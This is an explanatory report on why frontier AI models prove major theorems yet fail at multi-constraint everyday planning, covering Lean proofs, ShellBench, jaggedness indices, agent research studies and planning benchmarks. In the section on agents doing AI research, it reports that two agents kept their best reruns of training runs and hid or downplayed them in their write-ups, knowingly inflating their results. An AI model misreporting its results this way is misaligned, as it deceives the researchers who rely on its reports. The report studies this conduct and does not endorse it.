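# Why frontier AI models excel at research tasks yet fail at everyday planning with many constraints

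## What uneven capability means and how it is measured

An AI model has uneven capability when it performs well on some tasks but fails at others that people find easier. Researchers also call this jagged capability or a jagged frontier. The discussion centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

Two events of November 2026 show the contrast. On the 20th the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are spread out. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that Alpöge found it with Claude, a model from the company Anthropic. A day later came the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement that the proof is correct. (Lean is a language in which a computer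 can check a proof step by step.)

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks derived from real requests to personal AI assistants. One task required a plan that kept a child's school pickup covered, and 422 of 531 attempts across all 12 models failed to do so.

The number theory proof is a single success, while the school pickup figure is a failure rate that includes some small, cheap models. Together they don't show that the same model can do number theory but fails to plan a child's trip home from school. A fair comparison depends on how attempts were counted and graded in each case.

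### Attempts, conditions and grades

ShellBench tests models as agents, which act through tools over many steps, for example by reading files or sending messages. Each agent runs in a harness, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. Koc and colleagues ran their models in five harnesses. On average, the harness affected scores far less than the model did, but OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of attempts in one harness and 53.2% in another, so each score applies to a specific combination of model and harness.

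A constraint is a condition that a plan must meet, such as a budget or a closing time. An unstated constraint, which papers often call implicit or hidden, is one that the request does not mention but a competent person would respect. For example, someone who asks for a dinner suggestion expects the restaurant to be open without saying so.

Under all-or-nothing grading, one missed requirement fails the whole task, so even a low failure rate on each requirement can fail many attempts. In ShellBench, attempts met individual safety requirements 94% of the time, and a typical task had seven or eight requirements of all kinds. A model that met each of eight requirements 94% of the time, independently, would meet all eight in only 61% of attempts. Whether such strict grading is fair depends on the requirement. A dinner plan that ignores a guest's allergy should fail. On ShellBench's dinner task,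 however, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant but only 152 passed, mostly because the notes did not name the files the choice was based on.

Then there is the matter of repeated tries. Suppose someone asks an agent to move a dentist's appointment, and runs the same request three times from a fresh start. The first and third attempts succeed. The second puts the appointment on top of a work meeting. Three measures describe this result differently:

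- Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed, here two thirds.
- Pass@k is the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. With k = 3, this task counts as solved.
- Pass^k is the share of tasks solved in all k attempts. With k = 3, this task counts as failed.

Koc and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, the top scorer in ShellBench, had a pass@1 of 62.5%, a pass@3 of 75.1% and a pass^3 of 48.8%. If the model had the same 62.5% chance on every task, and attempts were independent, pass@3 would be about 95% and pass^3 about 24%. Instead, the model passed all three attempts on roughly half of the tasks, failed all three on a quarter, and had mixed results on the remaining quarter. The failures therefore cluster in particular tasks, and trying again helps less than one would expect from pass@1 alone.

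The choice of measure also favours research. A mathematician with a proof checker can run a model a thousand times and keep the one attempt that passes, so the relevant figure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A parent planning an afternoon has no checker and can carry out only one plan. If the parent delegates the pickup every school day, all five attempts in a week must succeed, so the relevant figure is roughly pass^5. This difference in measurement explains part of the apparent gap between theorems and errands, but not all of it, because the 422 failures in 531 attempts are already a single-attempt rate.

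### Where the idea comes from

The roboticist Hans Moravec noted in 1988, long before today's language models, that machines could be superhuman at some tasks while struggling with seemingly basic ones. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) summarise his explanation that high-level reasoning needs little computation compared with low-level perception. This fits a robot that cannot see a cup, but it doesn't explain failures on the school pickup task well, because that task is entirely text, and reading text is what these models do best. A closer precedent is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which handled complex language tasks after a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic.

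The phrase "jagged technological frontier" dates from 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues used it to describe a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some tasks and hurt their work on others that looked similar. A year later Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, wrote of "jagged intelligence". Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, quotes him as saying that some things work extremely well by human standards while some fail catastrophically, "and it's not always obvious which is which". Karpathy contrasted this with people, many of whose abilities are correlated and develop together.

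That correlation makes the failures surprising. An employer can assume that a gifted mathematician knows shops close in the evening, but cannot safely assume the same of a model that excels at mathematics. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans describes the imperfections as "local" and "opaque". A model answers one prompt correctly and gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same, and a small change of wording or formatting can change whether the answer is correct.

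"Jagged" therefore has two distinct meanings in this literature. It can describe unevenness between domains, as when a model is strong in mathematics and weak in visual puzzles. It can also describe unevenness within one domain, as when a model answers one question correctly and fails on a neighbouring one. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) uses the word to mean strong performance together with failures on particular inputs, which is closer to the second meaning. Failures scattered among near-identical questions are much harder to plan for than a weak domain, which a person can learn to work around.

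The gaps also change over time. Metz wrote that by April 2026, many of the weaknesses Karpathy and others had pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 had disappeared. A list of things AI can't do needs a date and the name of a model, and it becomes much less useful within a year.

### Measuring a profile

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that people often talk about jaggedness but do not measure it. Their proposal has four steps.

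Measuring uneven capability starts with choosing what to compare. One option is cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, which psychologists group into ten to twenty broad categories. Another is practical skills such as writing or coding, which are easier for users to interpret, but some official lists contain thousands of them. A third is deployed impacts, meaning the tasks people and firms use models for. These matter to policymakers but change with the economy.

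Next comes a human baseline for each task, either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. The model's score then becomes a distance from that baseline:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, μ is the human average and σ is the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread. A z of 1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the human average. Because a model may be far ahead of people on some tasks, Morris and colleagues cap z, for instance at 3 in either direction. The row of z-scores is the model's jaggedness profile.

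Last, they compress the profile into one number, the jaggedness index J, which is the standard deviation of the model's own z-scores:

J = √[ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the model's average z. J measures how much a model's performance varies across tasks, not how good it is overall, so J is 0 both for a model that beats people by the same margin on every task and for one that is equally bad at every task. The change in J from one model generation to the next shows whether performance is becoming more even across tasks.

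Morris and colleagues give an example with two Google models from 2025. It uses AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids.

| Model | z, mathematics | z, visual reasoning | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

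Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on the mathematics test, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average of 6.24 (the standard deviation was 3.5). On the visual puzzles it scored 41%, below the human average of 64.2%. Its successor scored 75% on the puzzles, which lowered J, the measure of unevenness, by 0.6.

Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the method, and it doesn't support broader conclusions. With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two scores. The mathematics test has 15 questions, so a perfect score gives a z of only 2.50. Gemini 3 Pro had almost no room to improve on that test, so any large gain on the puzzles was bound to lower J.

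The human baselines also differ. AIME entrants have already qualified through an earlier exam, while the puzzle baseline reflects ordinary people. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would presumably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and J would be about 2.0 and 1.3. J would still change in the same direction, but its size depends heavily on whom the model is compared with.

The cut-off creates a further problem for the contrast at the start, because with a limit of 3, a model that beats all but about one person in a thousand at mathematics gets the same score as one that proves the Riemann hypothesis. The limit sensibly keeps one extreme result from dominating the index, but once a model reaches it in its best subjects, J can only fall as the weak subjects catch up. Each z is also an average over a whole test, so the profile doesn't measure unevenness within a domain, and a model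 with a smooth profile could still fail to schedule the school pickup every other Tuesday.

### The choice of yardstick

A model is uneven if it fails tasks that are easy by some measure and passes tasks that are hard by the same measure. Raw scores can't replace the human baseline as that measure, because the 41% on visual puzzles and the 13.20 on a mathematics paper are not on the same scale, and whoever writes a test decides how hard to make it.

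Most writers measure a task's difficulty by how hard it is for people. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) ranks test questions by the probability that a competent human expert would answer correctly on the first attempt. That works for mathematics, but for planning a school pickup the relevant people are ordinary adults, and there is less evidence about how well they do than claims about "tasks anyone can do" suggest. ShellBench reports no human pass rate, and an adult searching through hundreds of cluttered files might well miss a condition too.

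Difficulty can instead be estimated from the models' own results. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research, scores agents' results against a human reference solution, then fits a statistical model to the scores to place agents and tasks on one scale. A task's difficulty is the strength at which an agent passes it half the time. On such a scale, unevenness would appear as strong agents failing tasks that weaker agents pass. But a task that every model fails would count as hard even if a ten-year-old could do it, so the scale would not show the contrast with human ability that people want explained.

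Human performance therefore remains the standard for comparison, despite its faults. People's abilities are also uneven, so Morris and colleagues use a group average and count a model as jagged only where its pattern differs from the human one. They acknowledge that the concept is anthropocentric. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) adds that "human-level" is neither a neutral target nor a single threshold, and that human intelligence often shows most clearly when goals conflict and information is partial. These conditions are common in family life but hard to turn into a test with a clean human average, so a profile assembled from existing benchmarks may leave out the everyday tasks that models fail. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also points out that there is no agreement on how to combine scores across domains. Examining what an errand demands is more useful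 than a single index for explaining why models can prove theorems but fail at errands.

### What everyday planning mixes together

A model making an everyday plan can fail to find the conditions, to satisfy them all at once, or to carry out the plan. ShellBench's dinner task illustrates these steps. A user, Zainab, asks for one dinner spot for that evening in a two-sentence request that comes with 180 files.

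The request contains none of the conditions, so the agent has to look for them elsewhere. A chat thread shows that one guest cannot eat shellfish, including shrimp paste, that another must avoid sesame, and that Zainab has to be back online by 8:45. A saved web page lists Marlowe Bistro as open until 22:00, but according to an email from that afternoon, it has closed for a private party. The budget appears in the thread only as "our usual spend", so the agent has to work out the amount from old receipts. Still, all of these conditions are written down, which makes them easier to find than one that exists only as common knowledge.

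Satisfying all the conditions together is a different task from satisfying each one separately, and only one candidate restaurant does so. Cicoria's price of £38 a head looks close to the usual spend, but the 13.5% service charge brings it to just over £43. A Thai restaurant has a table at 19:15 at its distant branch, while its nearer branch cannot leave out the shrimp paste.

The dinner task ends with a written note, so it does not test carrying out the plan. That would require keeping the booking and responding if the restaurant cancels. Over weeks, an agent must also remember what it has already promised and spent.

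Other cases separate these jobs better than the dinner task, which combines searching with satisfying several conditions at once. Planning puzzles mostly state every condition in the prompt, so the model's task is to satisfy them together. The car-wash question asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash a short distance away, and the answer depends only on one unstated condition, that the car has to get there. Running a small shop for months mainly tests carrying out plans. In the research case, nobody had to discover what would count as success, because the exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Lean's mathematical library, vetted by experts, before Alpöge began.

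## Research: proofs, AI experiments and paid professional work

The best evidence that AI models excel at research comes from mathematics, where in 2026 they settled problems that had been open for decades. Their results in AI research and in paid professional work are much weaker.

### A disproof in four dimensions

In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an unnamed internal model at OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture says that any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. The four-dimensional sphere is like the surface of a ball, but a position on it takes four coordinates instead of two. Topologists treat two spaces as the same if their points can be matched one-to-one, continuously in both directions. For a smooth match, the matching must also have a well-defined slope everywhere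 in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function y = x³, which is smooth, while its inverse, the cube root, is infinitely steep at zero.

A single counterexample refutes the conjecture, but proving that a space is a counterexample means ruling out every possible smooth matching. Mathematicians do this with an invariant, a quantity that must agree for any two smoothly equivalent spaces, so if it differs, no smooth matching exists. OpenAI's model gave two arguments of this kind. One uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had defined in earlier papers. Morrison (2026) points out in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that this proof follows a programme human mathematicians had already begun. The other argument counts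 monopoles, which are solutions to equations from physics, and OpenAI published a Lean version of it.

Neither account says how many agents or people OpenAI used, or how long the work took. The effort varied widely across other OpenAI results from the same autumn. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that the company used 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A month later, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each of those results took an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly $100 to $1,000.

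### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic asked its model Claude to rewrite a known proof so that Lean could check all of it. Human proofs skip obvious steps and rely on centuries of published work, and only a tiny fraction of that work exists in Lean. Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London had started a community project with the same goal in 2024, and mathematicians expected it to take years.

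Dozens of Claude agents finished the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, from 7 to 17 August 2026. The proof contains about 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Lean's main mathematical library. Anthropic's staff wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal, according to the company's timeline of the run, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who began the project, occasionally set priorities with messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

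The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, reports that they succeeded after Anthropic moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and three colleagues had built. Prove2Me stores every theorem statement in a graph that shows which results depend on which others, so an agent can look up what to attempt next instead of having to remember the plan. The proof was therefore partly due to the harness, which kept the long-term records that the agents had failed to keep.

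### Why failed attempts cost so little

Lean checks whether each step of a proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. An author must mark any gap with a visible placeholder, and a finished proof contains none. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes a search through 327,902 lines of Lean from OpenAI's release, which found no placeholders in the proof and no added axioms. Because Lean checks every step, a mathematician can keep the one attempt that passes and discard the rest unread.

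Lean can also check each theorem separately, which matters in a long project. If agents wrote 29,500 theorems without a checker, and each independently had a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be less than one in a trillion. With Lean, an agent that gets a theorem wrong finds out and tries again, so the error delays the project but doesn't spoil the result. A theorem that Lean has accepted also stays correct even if the rest of the project goes badly, so the failed early attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate.

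The agents in the Fermat run made many mistakes. On the third day, one relied on a false claim about the coefficients of certain functions and dropped its planned route when another agent pointed out the error. On the fourth day, an agent estimated that a lemma would take days, although its proof needed a theorem that the project had estimated would take months. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, one of the proof's main ingredients, but the agents finished it that evening. Estimates this poor would quickly cause trouble in planning a family's week, but they did little harm here because nothing depended on the proof being ready by a particular day.

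A proof checker cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Anthropic therefore used a separate program to confirm that its formal statement matched the version of Fermat's theorem already in Lean's library, and OpenAI adapted its statement of the Poincaré conjecture from the same library. Lean can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof that Lean 4.33.1 accepted. Lean's developers have fixed that bug, and OpenAI used a later version for the Poincaré proof. Anthropic also ran Claude's proof through independent checkers, which makes it unlikely that a flaw in one program explains the result.

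OpenAI's October release shows that this kind of work can succeed even when most attempts fail. The company had posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and published results on 372. By Leech and colleagues' account, 63% of those results were full solutions, or about 6% of the problems posed. Mathematicians had good reason to be astonished, since people had failed to solve these problems. The release also shows that errors can get through when checking is incomplete. Only 42% of the results came with a full Lean proof, and within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, while 14 others had needed repairs.

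### Agents as AI researchers

Agents have done less well at research on AI itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect that a table of data has drifted away from the kind a model can handle. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. It had six days, $3,000 of credit for model use, further credit for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers, after months of work on the same questions, then graded the results as reviewers.

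They rejected both. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the data paper scored 1.

The agents handled the engineering with almost no technical help. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and produced complete manuscripts. Nine of 11 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those the human authors had started with.

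The agents lacked judgment about which ideas deserved more work. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, gave up the ambitious ones when the tests failed, and never started over. An AI reviewer built into the set-up rejected every draft and identified many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. It is unclear how good the AI reviewer was, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects every paper regardless of quality would have seemed just as perceptive.

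Some of the agents' failures during this expert work had less to do with science than with everyday constraints of length, budget and time. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them unread. Both agents also left more than half of their model credit unspent, although they had instructions to use it and could check the balance at any time. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, the agent made the opposite mistake and spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

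Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also acknowledge that they have a known position in the debate over self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study's design. The scores may be somewhat harsh for these reasons, but the page count and unspent budgets don't depend on anyone's opinion.

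*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new technique for the later stages of training a model. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human-invented method that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It measured how much of that method's improvement over a strong baseline the agents could match.

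Sol reached 35% on a generous reading, but its method slowed training considerably, and at equal running time the figure was 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. This may understate the model's ability, because Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues.

Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, but Sol's write-up left the reruns out and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. The transcripts show that both agents knew this selection would inflate the figures. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Selecting the best run inflates the score because training results vary by chance. Suppose a worthless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between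 runs. The best of ten runs will then score about 53. Keeping the best of many attempts works with a proof checker, which passes only correct proofs, but a noisy score can be high by chance.

Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant cheating of this kind. Their agents started with attractive claims but dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which inflated its results on Epoch's task, reported a negative finding in their study. Neither study therefore settles how honestly AI agents report research in general, and anyone who relies on such a report still has to check it.

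Newer models did better on Epoch's task but still did not match the human method. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding that method, which was probably in its training data. It still had trouble making the method work, which suggests that the difficulty lay in implementation as well as in coming up with ideas.

A broader test, *RSI Bench*, supports the same conclusion. About 60 AI researchers contributed its 45 tasks, which range from choosing training data to speeding up a finished model. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, score each submission by how much of the gap between a working baseline and a perfect score it closes on a hidden test. For example, an agent that raises the share of problems solved from 11% to 74% closes 71% of the gap. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7%, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about the first and largest stage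 of training. A perfect score may be impossible on some tasks, so 29.7% is a poor measure of how far the model is from a human researcher. These figures may also soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, judge that abilities relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

### Paid work that people judge

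In most professional work, a client decides whether the result is good enough, without a proof checker or hidden test. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives agents real, paid freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent reached 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

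That is a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, on work that no program can check for correctness. The best model in Anthropic's comparison still falls short of the professional on more than half of the projects. Epoch AI's results on tasks from its own office were less favourable. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Both findings can be true, because a model can match a freelancer on many separate projects without being reliable enough to employ.

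GPT-6 Astra matched the professional on about 21% of the freelance projects and passed 62.5% of its attempts at the everyday personal errands in ShellBench. The percentages are not directly comparable, because a freelance project may involve far more work than an errand and the grading differs. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that expert work is easy for models and everyday work is hard.

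### Checkable and uncheckable work

The difference may instead be whether a program can check the work. This would explain why the same companies' models can prove theorems but write papers that reviewers reject, although both tasks require expertise. It would also explain why a 6% success rate is impressive in mathematics but would be useless for school pickups.

The AI research results show that this is too simple. Agents did poorly on Epoch's task and the RSI Bench tasks, even though all of them are scored automatically. But a training score provides much less useful feedback than a proof checker. Each measurement takes hours of expensive computing and varies by chance, and a low score doesn't show which part of an idea is at fault. Lean gives the same result every time, and when it rejects a proof, it identifies the step that failed.

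Having a fixed goal matters as much as checking the result. Claude's agents could not have finished the Fermat project by proving something easier, because the target was fixed in one line and a separate program compared the result with it. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could make a weaker claim whenever the evidence fell short, and they did. The Fermat agents also had a fixed overall route, because they followed a published version of Wiles's proof. They had to abandon individual steps but never had to decide whether the whole approach was a mistake, a decision the two AI research agents failed to make.

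The ten-page papers show another weakness in the simple version. A page count is easy to check, yet both agents submitted papers that were too long because nothing stopped them. A check helps only if someone builds it into the process. Scores on the *Remote Labor Index* also complicate the simple version, because they have risen steeply without any automatic check on the results.

Having a checker also doesn't explain how models find correct proofs. Checking random text would never have produced a counterexample in four dimensions, so the models must already be very good at mathematics. This may be because developers train them partly on tasks with automatic checks. With that qualification, the evidence fits the narrower claim that models are most dependable when the goal is fixed in advance and each attempt gets an easy, reliable check before it is used. That claim isn't specific to expert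 work, so if it is right, models should also do well on everyday plans when the request states every condition and a program can test each one.

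## Planning puzzles and travel itineraries

Planning puzzles test that prediction well, because their rules are complete and a program can check every step of an answer. Frontier models now solve such puzzles about as well as specialised planning software. They do much worse on travel itineraries, sometimes even when they are given every opening hour and travel time.

### A puzzle with three blocks

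Blocksworld is the usual teaching example. In a three-block version, C sits on A, and B stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A move takes one block and puts it on the table or on another block. The preconditions for a move are that nothing sits on the block being moved or on the block it lands on.

Three moves solve the puzzle: C goes to the table, B goes onto C, and A goes onto B. Each half of the goal is easy alone, but reaching either half too early blocks the other. Putting A on B right after moving C covers B, which then cannot go onto C. Putting B on C at the very start leaves A at the bottom of the pile. A day trip has the same structure when the cheapest museum slot falls at the only hour the restaurant has a table.

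Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, write a planning task as a list of five parts:

Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩

S is the set of possible states, here the 13 ways of arranging three blocks. A is the set of actions. γ gives the state that results from taking an action in a given state, and is undefined where the action's preconditions fail. s₀ is the starting state, and G is the set of states that meet the goal. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if every action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the last action leads to a state in G. Ten blocks have almost 59 million arrangements, so solving large puzzles requires an efficient search method.

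### Models against planning software

Programs that do this search are called classical planners. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) compared language models with three of them. The three included LAMA, which earlier studies had used for comparison, and Scorpion Maidu, the strongest of the three and a winner of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The researchers generated 360 new puzzles in eight families, from stacking blocks to running lifts, and later added models from 2026 to the comparison.

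The models had no tools, but they received the rules in the planners' formal language, two worked examples from other puzzle families and a list of common pitfalls. Each classical planner had half an hour per puzzle, and a separate program checked the models' plans. The models and planners then attempted the same puzzles with every name replaced by a random string. The renaming doesn't affect a classical planner, which never uses the meanings of words, but it removes clues that a language model could use, such as the fact that trucks drive.

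| Solver | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with scrambled names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Some of the puzzles were very large, with up to 477 blocks or solutions of more than 1,000 moves. GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a lift puzzle. One family, Childsnack, involves making and serving sandwiches to children, some of whom cannot eat gluten. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of its 45 puzzles and LAMA solved 18. Gemini can therefore follow a dietary restriction when it is stated as a rule.

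Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning text shows that it often recognised four of the eight puzzle families despite the scrambled names, so it might have been remembering similar puzzles from its training. But with scrambled names, it solved seven fewer puzzles in those four families and also seven fewer in the four it never recognised. Memory of well-known puzzles therefore doesn't seem to explain much of the result.

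Performance was uneven even here. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16 of 45 puzzles about planetary rovers, while the classical planner LAMA solved 34. Gemini also needed far more computing power than the classical planners, which typically solve a puzzle within seconds on one processor core. For problems already written in formal notation, a classical planner is probably still a better first choice than a language model.

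### A contrary result from October 2026

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues came to largely negative conclusions about language models' ability to plan. They described 50 small tasks in ordinary prose and kept a formal version of each for grading. Ten tasks had no solution. The best combination of model and prompting method produced valid plans for 31 of the other 40. When models had to act step by step instead of writing out a plan, the best result was 16.

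The two studies disagree mainly because they tested different models. The October study used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0, which date from 2024 and early 2025. None of them is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose them because they were testing prompting methods that other researchers had designed for non-reasoning models. The earlier study, by Corrêa and colleagues, supports this explanation, since GPT-4.1, which also lacks this training, solved only 20 of its 360 puzzles.

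Neither the difficulty of the puzzles nor the renaming explains the gap. The October puzzles were much smaller, with shortest solutions of 2 to 63 actions, so the older models failed at easier ones. The renaming was also milder, since it turned "airplane_1" into "air_4f77ec" but left action names readable. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well even when all the names were meaningless.

The drop from 31 to 16 is still interesting because acting step by step should never be harder than planning in advance in this set-up. An agent can read the whole description, write a complete plan and then carry it out. But the agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and an action with an unmet precondition ended the attempt.

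The older models also rarely noticed that a task was impossible, saying so in 32 of 360 attempts on the unsolvable tasks. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 refused 80% of requests with contradictory conditions and 75% of those that lacked a necessary tool. The earlier GPT-4o did much worse when a tool was missing, but it refused 78% of the contradictory requests, so the test shows little progress between generations on those.

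The kind of impossibility probably matters a great deal. A contradiction can be visible in the request itself, but in one of the October puzzles the destination city had lost its only truck, a problem that becomes clear only when someone traces the route. Everyday plans can be impossible in the same way, when each errand is reasonable but the afternoon is too short for all of them. GPT-5 was also much weaker when a request left out information it needed, refusing in only 40% of those cases.

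### From puzzles to itineraries

Researchers began testing language models on realistic trips in 2024. *TravelPlanner* (2024) required itineraries of several days that met a budget and other constraints, and GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan for 0.6% of the requests. Finding information was part of the difficulty. GPT-4 Turbo chose a sensible route between cities in only about half of its plans when it had to look everything up, but in more than 99% when it received the information in advance. Even then, more than a fifth of its plans broke the rule against using details from outside the supplied data.

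Reasoning models did somewhat better. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, reached 10% on the same benchmark when given all the necessary information (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*). These figures are now out of date, and later tests are considerably harder.

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes 120 travel tasks set in Chinese cities, each written in both Chinese and English. For each task, an agent searches databases of trains, flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, then writes a minute-by-minute schedule and a full budget. The paper's sample plan for a two-day trip to Nanjing for three people has 28 timed entries, including a 23-minute wait outside a museum that opens at nine.

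A program grades each plan in two parts. The common-sense score covers eight areas, including opening hours, the order of events and correct sums, and each area without faults earns an eighth of the marks. The personal score covers the wishes in the request, such as a three-star hotel with a washing machine, and is all-or-nothing. A plan counts as fully correct only if both scores are perfect.

In January 2026 the best model was GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. It averaged 88.5% on common sense and 83.3% on personal wishes, but only 35.0% of its plans were fully correct.

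The same models appear in both the puzzle study and the travel benchmark, which allows a direct comparison that wasn't possible with theorems and school pickups. Gemini 3 Pro solved 233 of the 360 puzzles, one fewer than the best classical planner, and GPT-5 solved 205. On the travel tasks, GPT-5 got 18.9% of plans fully correct and Gemini 3 Pro got 0.7%. Although the percentages depend on how hard each set of tasks is, the reversal in the two models' ranking does not, and it shows that skill at formal planning is a poor guide to skill at planning a trip.

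Scores have risen quickly since. Qwen (2026), the Alibaba team that created DeepPlanning, later added Claude Opus 4.6 to its leaderboard with 61.5% of travel plans fully correct, compared with 22.7% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The leading models of late 2026 are several generations ahead of Opus 4.6 and would probably score well above 61.5%.

Researchers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, set a test with tighter schedules. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldTravel*, wrote 150 tasks in five European cities, with an average of more than 15 constraints each. The strict ones concern time. Some attractions admit visitors only at certain hours, restaurants close in the afternoon, and each visit has a minimum length. Between any two activities i and j, the schedule must also satisfy

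sⱼ ≥ fᵢ + τᵢⱼ + δⱼ

Here sⱼ is the start time of the next activity, fᵢ is the end time of the previous one, τᵢⱼ is the travel time between them, and δⱼ is how early the traveller has to arrive. If a museum visit ends at 12:30, the next activity is 20 minutes away and visitors must arrive 15 minutes early, that activity can't start before 13:05. If its last free slot is at 13:00, the museum visit has to move, which may also require changes to the morning's schedule.

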